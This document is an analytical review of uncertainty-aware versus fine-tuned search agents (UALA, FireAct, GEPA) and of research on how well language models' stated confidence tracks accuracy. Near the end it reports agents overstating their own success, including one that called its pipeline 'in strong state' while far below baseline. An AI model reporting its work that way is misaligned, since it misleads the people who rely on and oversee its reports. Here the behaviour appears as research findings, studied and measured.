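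These gains are larger than FireAct's, but FireAct's baseline already had worked examples in its prompt, while GEPA's had one-line instructions that a person could have quickly improved. The agents, models and search tools also differ. A fair comparison would use the same few hundred examples to fine-tune an agent and, separately, to optimise the original agent's prompt.

GEPA needed 6,871 runs of the system for HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B, mostly to compare prompts on the selection set. Across the six tasks, it found its best prompts after 79 to 737 runs on the feedback questions, so the lessons came from few examples. It also works with commercial models whose weights the builder can't change. A prompt can be reused with another model, whereas a LoRA matrix fits only the model it was trained on, so replacing that model means training again. The instructions that GEPA wrote for Qwen3-8B raised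 GPT-4.1 Mini to 65.7% on HotpotQA, even though they weren't adapted to the new model.

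## The direct comparison and what it shows

The claim that using uncertainty helps more than fine-tuning when data are scarce rests on Han and colleagues' comparison of UALA with eight fine-tuned agents on HotpotQA and StrategyQA. UALA scored higher than all eight, but only three of its leads are clearly larger than chance would produce. Most of each of these three leads comes from answering without a search tool, which requires no measure of uncertainty.

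### Using the same 500 questions twice

For each task, Han and colleagues used the same 500 training questions for both methods. For UALA, the model answered them without tools, and its right answers set the threshold. For fine-tuning, a ReAct agent running on ChatGPT attempted them, and the trajectories that ended in a right answer became training data, 162 for HotpotQA and 283 for StrategyQA.

To match the 500 trajectories in FireAct, they then ran another 1,000 questions per task, which raised the totals to 512 and 567. These larger sets therefore used three times as many labelled questions as UALA did. (The StrategyQA total is odd. The first 500 questions gave 283 successes and the next 1,000 only 284, which would make more sense if there had been 500 extra questions.)

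GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-70B with LoRA. The test sets had 500 questions for HotpotQA and 229 for StrategyQA. The table gives the percentage of exact matches, and its UALA results come from the version that estimates uncertainty from token probabilities.

| Method | HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA, Llama-2-70B | StrategyQA, GPT-3.5 | StrategyQA, Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
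| No tool, one answer | 34.8 | 35.6 | 57.6 | 65.9 |
| No tool, most common of nine answers | 39.4 | 37.4 | 58.5 | 67.7 |
| ReAct prompt | 32.0 | 32.4 | 55.5 | 58.1 |
| Fine-tuned on 162 or 283 trajectories | 27.8 | 27.8 | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| Fine-tuned on 512 or 567 trajectories | 33.8 | 30.0 | 64.9 | 64.6 |
| UALA | 38.2 | 36.4 | 65.6 | 69.0 |

When the model answers once without a tool, it uses chain of thought on HotpotQA and answers directly on StrategyQA, as in UALA's first step.

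On HotpotQA, both models did worse after training on 162 trajectories than they did with a ReAct prompt, and Llama-2-70B still did worse after 512. On StrategyQA, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 5 to 9 points over the prompt. Some of that gain may have come from finishing within the step limit more often. The prompted GPT-3.5 agent sometimes ran out of steps, and with a direct answer as the fallback in those cases, it scored 61.6%, slightly more than the agent trained on 283 trajectories.

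### Running costs

UALA searched much less than ReAct and wrote much less text.

| | Tool calls, ReAct | Tool calls, UALA | Output tokens, no tool | Output tokens, ReAct | Output tokens, UALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 | 2,114 | 403 | 29,152 | 308,480 | 86,893 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-2-70B | 2,094 | 350 | 28,957 | 403,132 | 95,984 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-3.5 | 709 | 134 | 1,134 | 113,106 | 22,721 |
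| StrategyQA, Llama-2-70B | 890 | 298 | 229 | 169,543 | 56,916 |

It made 67% to 83% fewer tool calls and produced 66% to 80% fewer output tokens. On HotpotQA, the average time per question fell from 12 to 3 seconds with GPT-3.5, and from 180 to 70 seconds with Llama-2-70B on a single graphics card.

Han and colleagues don't report tool calls, token counts or running times for the fine-tuned agents, so the experiment doesn't show which method is more efficient to run. An agent trained only on search trajectories probably searches on nearly every question. But it has no worked examples to process, and in FireAct's own test, leaving them out saved about as much time as UALA does.

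Preparing UALA takes less compute than fine-tuning. Judging by the test questions, answering 500 HotpotQA questions by chain of thought takes about 29,000 output tokens, while collecting ReAct trajectories for them takes about 308,000. Fine-tuning also requires compute for training.

### Which differences could be chance

An accuracy p measured on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). This is 2.2 percentage points for UALA's 38.2% on 500 questions and 2.1 for the fine-tuned agent's 33.8%. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2.2² + 2.1²), or 3.0 points, so UALA's lead of 4.4 points is about 1.5 standard errors. Two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time.

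| Test | Trajectories | UALA's lead, points | Standard error, points | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 | 162 | 10.4 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 | 512 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-2-70B | 162 | 8.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-2-70B | 512 | 6.4 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-3.5 | 283 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-3.5 | 567 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
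| StrategyQA, Llama-2-70B | 283 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| StrategyQA, Llama-2-70B | 567 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.0 |

The three leads above two standard errors are all on HotpotQA, so none of the StrategyQA differences is clear. The 0.7-point lead on StrategyQA is only one or two questions. (Neither 64.9% nor 65.6% is a possible score on 229 questions. The main results give UALA 65.5%, which is 150 right answers, and the fine-tuned agent must have had 148 or 149.) UALA leads in all eight comparisons, which is some evidence for it, but these aren't eight independent tests because each UALA score appears twice and both models answered the same questions.

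A paired test would be more sensitive. It would count only the questions that one agent got right and the other got wrong, because the rest don't help show which agent is better. UALA's 4.4-point lead is 22 of the 500 questions, which would be significant at the usual 5% level if the agents' outcomes differed on fewer than about 127 questions. The paper reports only totals, not each agent's result on every question, so readers can't count how many outcomes differed.

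These standard errors also leave out variation in training. Fine-tuning again with a different random order of examples could give a different score, but the paper reports only one score for each training set.

### How much of the lead comes from uncertainty

UALA first answers without tools, while the fine-tuned agent always works as a ReAct agent. Chain of thought alone scored higher than ReAct on HotpotQA, so UALA has an advantage there before it measures any uncertainty. Its lead over a fine-tuned agent is the difference between the score without tools and the fine-tuned agent's score, plus whatever the threshold and the extra searches add.

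| Test | Trajectories | UALA's lead | From answering without tools | From the threshold and searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 | 162 | 10.4 | 7.0 | 3.4 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 | 512 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-2-70B | 162 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 0.8 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-2-70B | 512 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-3.5 | 567 | 0.7 | −7.3 | 8.0 |
| StrategyQA, Llama-2-70B | 567 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

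With Llama-2-70B on HotpotQA, using the threshold and the searches gave four more right answers out of 500 than chain of thought alone. The gains were similarly small for the versions with 7 billion parameters (1.0 point) and 13 billion (0.8 points). For these models, the experiment mainly shows that ReAct was a poor way to answer the questions, with or without fine-tuning.

The 3.4-point gain for GPT-3.5 is probably real. UALA's answers differ from chain of thought only on the questions it searched, about 95 by the earlier estimate. Chain of thought got about 17 of those right and UALA about 34, so one method can be right and the other wrong on at most 51 questions. The net gain of 17 is therefore at least 2.4 standard errors. But the gain doesn't show that the uncertainty score identified gaps in the model's knowledge, because on HotpotQA the score may largely reflect answer length.

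Taking the most common answer from nine chains of thought scored 39.4% on HotpotQA with GPT-3.5 and 37.4% with Llama-2-70B, slightly more than UALA in both cases. This method needs no search tool and no labelled questions beyond the worked examples in the prompt, but it requires about three times as much output text as UALA. Compared with this method, the 500 labels saved tokens but did not improve accuracy.

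The threshold looks more useful on StrategyQA, where the score is the actual probability of a single token. UALA raised GPT-3.5 from 132 right answers to 150, while voting added only two. But this gain is hard to explain. At ReAct's usual rate of about three calls per question, UALA's 134 calls would cover about 43 questions. If the model had already been right on half of those, as it would be by guessing, it would have needed to get more than 90% of them right with search to produce the gain, yet ReAct got 55.5% right overall.

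More likely, the doubtful answers were worse than guesses, which could happen if the model tended to answer "no" when unsure. Someone with 500 labelled questions could correct such a bias without searching. This explanation is tentative because the estimate depends on how many calls each doubtful question took.

A threshold can also lower accuracy when the tool is bad. On MMLU, where Han and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, Llama-2-70B scored 64.7% by answering directly, 30.7% with a ReAct prompt and 56.7% with UALA. Returning to the first answer whenever a search produced no answer raised UALA's score to 69.8%. With GPT-3.5, UALA with this fallback scored 71.4%, compared with 69.0% for direct answers. An agent that has already produced an answer should keep it as a fallback, since this takes no extra computation.

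In the opposite case, the tool-using method is better than the model alone. Han and colleagues combined UALA with CRITIC, a 2023 method in which the model checks its answer with Google searches and revises it. On HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 scored 41.0% with 1,500 tool calls when it revised every answer, and 39.0% with 597 calls when it revised only the doubtful ones. The threshold cut tool calls by 60% and may have reduced accuracy slightly. It would probably do the same for a well-trained search agent, such as the GPT-3.5 agent in FireAct, which scored 11 points higher than the same model using chain of thought.

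### Differences from FireAct

The re-run departed from the original FireAct method in several ways, and most of them probably made fine-tuning look worse.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on trajectories from GPT-4, while the re-run used trajectories from another version of GPT-3.5. Keeping only the successful trajectories still provides some information about which attempts work, but the training data then has no examples from a better agent. This may be why 512 trajectories raised GPT-3.5's score by only 1.8 points over the ReAct prompt in the re-run, when 500 from GPT-4 had raised it by 7.8. The two gains differ by about 1.4 standard errors, so chance could also account for much of the difference.

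Yes-or-no questions pose a further problem because an agent can guess the right answer. The ReAct agent failed on 217 of the 500 StrategyQA training questions, perhaps 50 of them because it never reached an answer. If the other roughly 167 failures were random guesses, about as many of its correct answers were lucky guesses, which would be more than half of the 283 "successful" trajectories. A better teacher would have produced fewer lucky guesses.

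One reason to use a weaker teacher is that access to GPT-4 is an extra resource, which Han and colleagues gave to neither method. Their version fits a builder who has no better model than the one being trained. But many builders do have one, and they could also send it the questions their agent is unsure about.

The GPT-3.5 agents started from different models. UALA and the ReAct baseline used gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, while the fine-tuned agent was built on the chat model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. In FireAct's tests on HotpotQA, the chat model scored 22.4% with direct answers and 28.0% with chain of thought. The instruct model scored 29.8% and 34.8% in the UALA paper. Prompts and test questions may have differed, but both gaps are more than two standard errors. UALA may therefore have started with a model that was about seven points better at answering without tools. The Llama-2-70B comparison avoids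 this problem because both methods started from the same weights.

The papers also used different search tools. The UALA paper used ReAct's limited Wikipedia tool for HotpotQA and StrategyQA, while FireAct used Google, which often returns the answer itself. On HotpotQA, prompted ReAct agents scored almost the same with Wikipedia (32.0%) as with Google (31.4%), so the tool is unlikely to explain much of the difference in results there. But on StrategyQA, they scored 55.5% with Wikipedia and 61.0% with Google.

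Finally, the re-run used only ReAct trajectories for training, without the chains of thought that had helped FireAct so much on StrategyQA. UALA is designed to choose between answering and searching, but the fine-tuned model it was compared with had no examples of that choice in its training data.

### The comparison with FireAct's published results

In an appendix, Han and colleagues compare UALA with the scores that Chen and colleagues had published for GPT-3.5. This comparison restores the GPT-4 teacher and the chains of thought. Chen and colleagues had trained their FireAct agent on 2,470 examples from all three tasks. Han and colleagues use the version of UALA that was generally the most accurate, which samples nine extra answers and returns to its first answer when a search fails.

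| Task | ReAct in FireAct paper | FireAct | Gain | ReAct in UALA paper | UALA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 31.4 | 39.6 | 8.2 | 32.0 | 41.2 | 9.2 |
| StrategyQA | 61.0 | 72.9 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 66.9 | 11.4 |
| MMLU | 58.6 | 65.8 | 7.2 | 55.8 | 72.2 | 16.4 |

On StrategyQA, FireAct gained slightly more than UALA in percentage points, and its final score was six points higher. UALA's relative gain was larger, 20.5% against 19.5%, because its baseline was lower. The paper's statement that UALA improves more on all three tasks is therefore true of StrategyQA only in relative terms.

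The gains on HotpotQA and StrategyQA are too close to tell apart, because the standard error of the difference between them is at least four points. The difference on MMLU is about 2.2 standard errors, but most of UALA's 16.4-point gain there comes from dropping ReAct. Answering directly without any tool already scored 69.0%, 3.2 points below UALA.

On HotpotQA, the FireAct agent trained on searches and chains of thought for that task alone reached 41.0% accuracy, practically the same as UALA's 41.2%. FireAct drew on a pool of 2,000 labelled questions and a GPT-4 teacher. UALA used only 500 questions but had to generate nine extra answers for every question. FireAct therefore spent the money before deployment, while UALA spends it on every question.

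### What a fair test would include

The most informative design would compare a prompted agent and a fine-tuned agent, each with and without an uncertainty threshold, with all four built on the same model and using the same search tool. This would separate the benefit of better searching from the benefit of searching selectively. The comparison should also report results for chain of thought and majority voting, because these simple methods did as well as most of the agents on HotpotQA.

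The fine-tuned agent needs its own threshold, set on questions it did not train on, because a model is likely to be unusually confident about its training examples. With 500 labels, the builder might use 300 to collect trajectories and 200 to set the threshold. At GPT-4's success rate in FireAct, those 300 labels would give about 126 trajectories, enough to help GPT-3.5 but probably not Llama-2.

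By a rough estimate, fine-tuning the search agent in UALA with GPT-3.5 might raise its HotpotQA accuracy from 38.2% to about 40%. Of the 95 questions that UALA searched for, it got about 34 right. It would get about 42 right if fine-tuning improved the search agent by a quarter, as it did in FireAct. The gain is small because so few questions reach the search agent. A better agent would justify a lower threshold and more searches, so the threshold should be set again after fine-tuning.

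Both methods should have access to the same stronger model. If one agent trains on GPT-4's trajectories, the other should be allowed to send some of the questions it is unsure about to GPT-4. Their total budgets for trajectories, training, output tokens and searches should also match over the agent's expected lifetime. Training costs the same whether the agent answers a thousand questions or a million, while the cost of extra samples and searches grows with every question. The better method may therefore depend on how many questions the agent answers.

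The test set should also be larger. Detecting a true difference of 4.4 points 80% of the time would take about 1,900 questions if the results were independent, or about 1,000 in a paired test where the agents disagree on a quarter of the questions. HotpotQA's development set is large enough, with 7,405 questions.

### Later studies

A brief search found no study that repeated the comparison between UALA and FireAct with models from 2025 or 2026. Xu and colleagues' TriviaQA experiment is similar in that it compared a threshold with fine-tuning on the same models, but its fine-tuning taught the models when to search rather than how.

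*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study that combines training with uncertainty. At each decision, the model can answer, call a tool, ask the user for missing information or say that it can't help. The researchers measure uncertainty by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the words of its response.

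They first trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking by rewarding right decisions alone. The share of its wrong decisions that had low uncertainty rose from 34.5% to 70.2%, so a threshold on perplexity would have missed more mistakes after training than before. Their own method, TRUST, multiplies the reward for the decision by

c = σ(m/0.1)

where m is the average perplexity of wrong decisions minus that of right ones, and σ is the same function as in Platt scaling. If wrong decisions have a perplexity of 1.3 and right ones 1.1, c is 0.88. If the values are the other way round, c is 0.12. The model therefore earns more when its uncertainty also separates right decisions from wrong ones.

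All results in the table are for Qwen3-4B-Thinking on When2Call, a test of these four-way decisions. AUQ and SAGE-Agent are existing methods that use uncertainty without training the model.

| Method | Accuracy | Hallucinated tool calls | False direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.4% | 41.5% | 17.1% |
| AUQ, no training | 56.4% | 45.7% | 23.0% |
| SAGE-Agent, no training | 73.4% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
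| Training on decisions only | 72.5% | 5.7% | 24.8% |
| TRUST | 80.8% | 17.8% | 5.1% |

Training on decisions alone did no better than SAGE-Agent, which left the weights unchanged. Training with the uncertainty reward did clearly better than either, which is the best sign so far that combining fine-tuning with uncertainty calibration can work better than using one alone. AUQ made the model worse, so using uncertainty doesn't always help.

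Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning rather than supervised trajectories, and they did not set out to test small training sets. The training seems to have improved decisions more than searching. On BFCL-V4, a wider test of tool use, TRUST raised the overall score from 38.6 to 48.0, but its web-search score fell from 6.0 to 3.0.

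## How far a model's stated confidence can be trusted

The simplest way to find out how sure a model is of an answer is to ask it. This is possible with every commercial model, including those that no longer return token probabilities, and takes only a few extra tokens. Han and colleagues tried it in UALA and judged it unreliable. Experiments from 2026 confirm that stated confidence is usually too high. It can still be useful for ranking correct answers above wrong ones, but how well it does this varies widely between tasks.

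### Ways to ask

A model can give its answer and its confidence together. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for example, the model returns the letter of an option and a probability from 0 to 100. The model can also answer first and then rate its confidence in that answer in a second step, as in *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), which uses a scale from 0 to 99. Some researchers ask for a phrase such as "almost certain" and convert it to the midpoint of a range of probabilities.

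The model can also evaluate whether its own answer is true. Its confidence is then P(True), the probability it assigns to the word "True". *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) mentions this measure alongside P(IK), short for "I know", which estimates whether the model can answer a question correctly. P(True) requires token probabilities, so it isn't available for many of the strongest commercial models.

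A model generates a stated confidence such as "95%" the same way it generates any other text, by choosing tokens that are probable after the text so far. No step in this process looks up the probability the model gave to its answer. Suppose a model gives "1844" a probability of 0.4 as the founding year of a magazine, and outputs that year. The confidence it then states depends on what tends to follow such answers in its training, so it may be "95%" whether the probability of "1844" was 0.4 or 0.9.

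A mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its token probability isn't always a fault, because the token probability covers only one wording of the answer. If a model gives "Arthur's Magazine" a probability of 0.5 and "the magazine Arthur's" 0.4, the two add up to 0.9 for the same answer, so a stated confidence of 90% would describe the model's uncertainty better than 0.5 does.

### Where the number comes from inside the model

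A model might work out its confidence only when asked for it, or as soon as it has answered. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested which happens in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. A language model processes text from left to right, so its internal state at the line break can't depend on the request that follows.

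Changing the model's internal state at the line break after its answer changed its confidence rating. When the researchers copied this state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Shifting the state in a "high confidence" direction raised the rating, but doing so one token later had no effect. The researchers also blocked the model from reading parts of the earlier text when it wrote the rating. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did, while blocking the line break changed about 21%. The model therefore seems to assess its answer just after giving it and retrieve that assessment later. The effects are partial, so this is probably not the only way it produces the rating.

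Six measures based on token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, so the model's assessment is not a readout of those probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues interpret it as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, it was no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones on TriviaQA, where stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 and the average log-probability of the answer's tokens had 0.75. Because the two overlap so little, combining them might work better than using either alone, which someone with labelled answers could check.

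Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that smaller models, here those with 7 and 8 billion parameters, contain good information about their own accuracy but fail to use it. For Qwen2.5-7B, a simple linear formula applied to the internal state explained up to 55% of the variation in how often the model got new questions right. A second formula predicted the confidence the model would state. The two formulas relied on nearly unrelated directions in the internal state, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

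That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. The model's internal state has thousands of dimensions, and in a space that large most pairs of directions are almost at right angles. And two formulas at right angles can still give correlated results if the states themselves vary in a correlated way. The correlation between stated confidence and accuracy is a more direct test.

They also found that the directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26, when the model only rated its chance of answering correctly. When it solved the problem and rated itself in the same response, the two directions were opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63. Asking for the confidence rating in a separate step may therefore help, at least with small models, and is easy to try.

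Zhao and colleagues looked for the parts of two 3-billion-parameter models that inflate confidence. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, replaced the wrong answer with the right one, and asked the model to rate its confidence again. For some questions the rating rose, but for others it fell sharply, so the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the right one. The researchers used the questions where the rating fell to locate the responsible components, which were mostly in the middle and later layers.

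Suppressing ten of these components in Llama-3.2-3B reduced its ECE on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.570 to 0.018 and its Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161. But a model that stated 20% confidence in every answer and was right 20% of the time would score almost the same (an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.160), so the ratings may still not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A gentler intervention gave a worse ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146). Both interventions require access to the model's internals, whereas Platt scaling needs only its stated numbers and some labels.

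### UALA's test

Han and colleagues had GPT-3.5 state a confidence from 0 to 1 with each answer to the 500 HotpotQA questions. The agent searched when that confidence fell below a threshold. The table compares the results at five thresholds with those from the token-based score in UALA's main experiment.

| Score | Threshold | Accuracy | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.1 | 37.2% | 29 |
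| Stated confidence | 0.3 | 37.4% | 69 |
| Stated confidence | 0.5 | 37.2% | 87 |
| Stated confidence | 0.7 | 37.2% | 97 |
| Stated confidence | 0.9 | 34.4% | 1,109 |
| Token-based score | 0.9 quantile of right answers | 38.2% | 403 |

At thresholds up to 0.7, the token-based score leads by 0.8 to 1.0 points, a difference of four or five questions that could easily be due to chance.

The agent made 97 tool calls with a confidence threshold of 0.7 and 1,109 with a threshold of 0.9. At ReAct's average of 4.2 calls per question, these correspond to about 23 and 262 questions. So only about 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.7, and nearly half were between 0.7 and 0.9. Han and colleagues attribute the jump in searches to the large number of answers above 0.9, but those answers don't trigger a search. The extra searches must come from answers between the two thresholds, perhaps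 including many at exactly 0.9 if the agent also searched when confidence equalled the threshold.

Either way, the stated confidence was too high. If 95% of answers had a confidence of at least 0.7, the average was at least 0.67, but only about 37% of answers were right, so the ECE was at least 0.30. Exact match also marks some right answers as wrong. If 28% of the answers it rejected were right, the rate Yao and colleagues found, accuracy would be about 55% and the ECE at least 0.12.

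The experiment gives little evidence about whether stated confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. The researchers used evenly spaced thresholds for stated confidence but set the token-based threshold using labelled answers. They could have applied the same 0.9 quantile to the stated numbers. This might not have helped, because a model that writes little besides 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 leaves only a few thresholds to choose from, and each would send either a large block of questions to the tool or none. The paper's verdict of "unreliable" holds for the stated numbers as probabilities, but it reports no AUROC for them, so how well they rank answers remains an open question.

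### Two findings from 2023

Han and colleagues adapted their prompts from *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which reported a more favourable result. The paper tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, all trained with human feedback (people's judgements of the models' answers). On three sets of questions, the models' stated confidence was typically better calibrated than their token probabilities, often halving ECE. Xiong and colleagues (2023) found that stated confidence was often too high, although calibration tended to improve in more capable models, according to a summary by ffrench-Constant and colleagues.

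These findings are compatible because stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities and still be too high. For example, if token probabilities have an ECE of 0.40 and stated confidence has an ECE of 0.20, the error is halved, but the model may still overstate its accuracy by 20 points. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes the earlier results in the same way.

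Stated confidence may have outperformed token probabilities partly because training with human feedback had made the token probabilities less well calibrated. Tian and colleagues note that models' probabilities are remarkably well calibrated before this training, and that some studies had found very poor calibration afterwards.

UALA, however, only needs confidence scores to rank answers, and *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that the entropy of the token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than stated confidence does. It also reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly the maximum confidence for over 90% of their answers when the prompt simply asks for a percentage. A threshold on stated confidence can therefore do little to separate these models' right answers from their wrong ones.

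### Frontier models on questions and conjectures

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 commercial models, the newest from early 2026, on 200 unpublished four-option questions. A quarter of the questions concern spatial reasoning, a quarter precise arithmetic and a quarter single words in well-known books. The rest are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model that guessed at random and stated 25% every time would have a Brier score of 0.1875.

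Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103 (lower is better). GPT-5 scored 0.117 with its standard reasoning effort, 0.121 with high effort and 0.141 with low effort. Five models did worse than random guessing at 25%. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and nearly always stated a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80%. Within each family, the larger models did better, but newer models didn't always beat older ones.

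The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it should also be compared with the score the same answers would get if they all had the same stated confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% right. Stating 82.7% for every answer would have given it a Brier score of 0.143, and varying its confidence reduced that by 28%. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 70.5% right and scored 0.105, half of the 0.208 that a constant 70.5% would give. The volunteer's results in the four categories average 66%, so one of these figures may be wrong, but using 66% instead barely changes the comparison. By this measure, the volunteer was better than Gemini at telling which answers were doubtful. However, one person is a small sample, and the unknowable questions make the task easier than usual because anyone who recognises them can write 25%.

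The best models were also somewhat too cautious. Claude Opus 4.6 understated its accuracy in all four categories. On the unknowable questions, strong models stated 25% confidence but were right much more often, perhaps because the answer options contained clues.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) used a much harder test in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving in one or two sessions. The model gave a probability for each, then spent up to three weeks trying to prove or disprove them. The researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87.

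The model estimated its chance of success at 61.7% on average, but it solved 9 of the 87 tasks, or 10.3%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for stating 50% every time. The estimates still partly separated the tasks it solved from those it failed, with an AUROC of 0.714.

| Stated chance | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
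| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

With only nine successes, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.10, so it is roughly two standard errors above guessing. The real uncertainty is larger because several of the solved problems shared a proof idea. The estimates may also be inflated, because the model had to supply 100 problems with at least a 50% chance of success and could comply by writing 50% next to harder ones. Even so, the 17 problems rated 75% or higher included four of the nine that were solved, while 17 chosen at random would include fewer than two on average.

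### Agents that judge their own work

Agents must estimate whether a long series of actions will succeed, which is harder than rating one answer. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a test in which an agent changes real software and hidden tests check the result. For each task, the same model estimated the chance of success at different times:

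- before the work, after reading the task and the existing code
- during the work, when the agent had used 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps
- after the work, when reviewing the finished change
- after the work, with instructions to look for bugs first

The estimating agent could read files but not run the tests. The table leaves out estimates made during the work. Some of its averages are recalculated from the reported gap between estimate and success rate.

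| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| ECE after | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
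| ECE after looking for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

Gemini succeeded on 22% of the tasks but predicted 77% after reviewing its work. Before starting, it predicted 99%, which left almost no room to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. A constant estimate equal to each model's success rate would have had Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, better than the models' own best scores of 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26 in the before-and-after tests. Someone could have estimated those success rates by labelling a sample of earlier tasks.

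Reviewing a finished change didn't help the models distinguish success from failure. All three had a slightly higher AUROC before the work than after it, though differences this small could easily be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible change makes the reviewer overlook the difficulty of the task. In one example, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it couldn't confirm the name of a browser setting. After seeing code that looked sensible, it estimated 82%, but the change failed.

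Confidence fell during 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Claude's average confidence dropped from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, with a slightly larger drop in the successful runs. An agent that gave up when its confidence fell would therefore be about as likely to abandon a run that would have succeeded as one that would have failed.

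Expected calibration error (ECE) improved as the estimates fell towards the true success rate, but the estimates did not get better at ranking successes above failures. Claude's ECE was 0.19 halfway through, compared with 0.24 when it looked for bugs, and GPT's ECE was also 0.19 at the 75% mark. The AUROCs at those points were 0.52 for Claude and 0.53 for GPT, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance.

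### What the bug-finding prompt adds

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered all three models' estimates. The reviewer may have found real faults, or the instruction may have made it more pessimistic about everything. Kaddour and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by comparing the drop in estimates for changes that worked with the drop for changes that failed.

For GPT, the estimates fell by 0.11 for working changes and 0.12 for failed ones, so the prompt lowered confidence almost equally whether or not the change worked. Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates lowered them far more accurately, with an ECE of 0.01 instead of 0.30. Estimates fell by 0.05 for working changes and 0.18 for failed ones with Gemini, and by 0.08 and 0.16 with Claude. These two models may have found real problems, but the difference between working and failed changes is not statistically significant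 for either model with 100 tasks.

In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of working to a one-line change that added a missing identifier to a library catalogue's search, but the change failed. A more useful review came from a reviewer told to find bugs, which followed the data further, found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave the change a 25% chance.

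The prompt reduced the share of failed changes that received an estimate of 70% or more, from 72% to 45%. It also more than doubled the price of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52. A builder with labelled tasks should therefore check whether the prompt raises AUROC, because if it only lowers the average estimate, Platt scaling does the same for almost nothing.

Agreement between models is not a safe substitute for a model's stated confidence. Before attempting the tasks, all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of them, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. The overconfidence isn't explained by models favouring their own work. On 25 tasks, GPT was 74% confident in its own changes and 51% in Gemini's, but Gemini was 72% confident in its own and 91% in GPT's.

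Agents also express confidence in the comments they write as they work. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) had agents try to improve on published machine-learning methods. Their main agent, which used GPT-5, beat the existing baseline in 1 of 15 runs. In another run, on a reinforcement learning task, an agent wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its method was scoring about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline. Agents tended to make such remarks after changing code or launching a job, before any results had come in. The researchers picked these examples from long records and did not count how often the agents were right, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

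### Ranking answers

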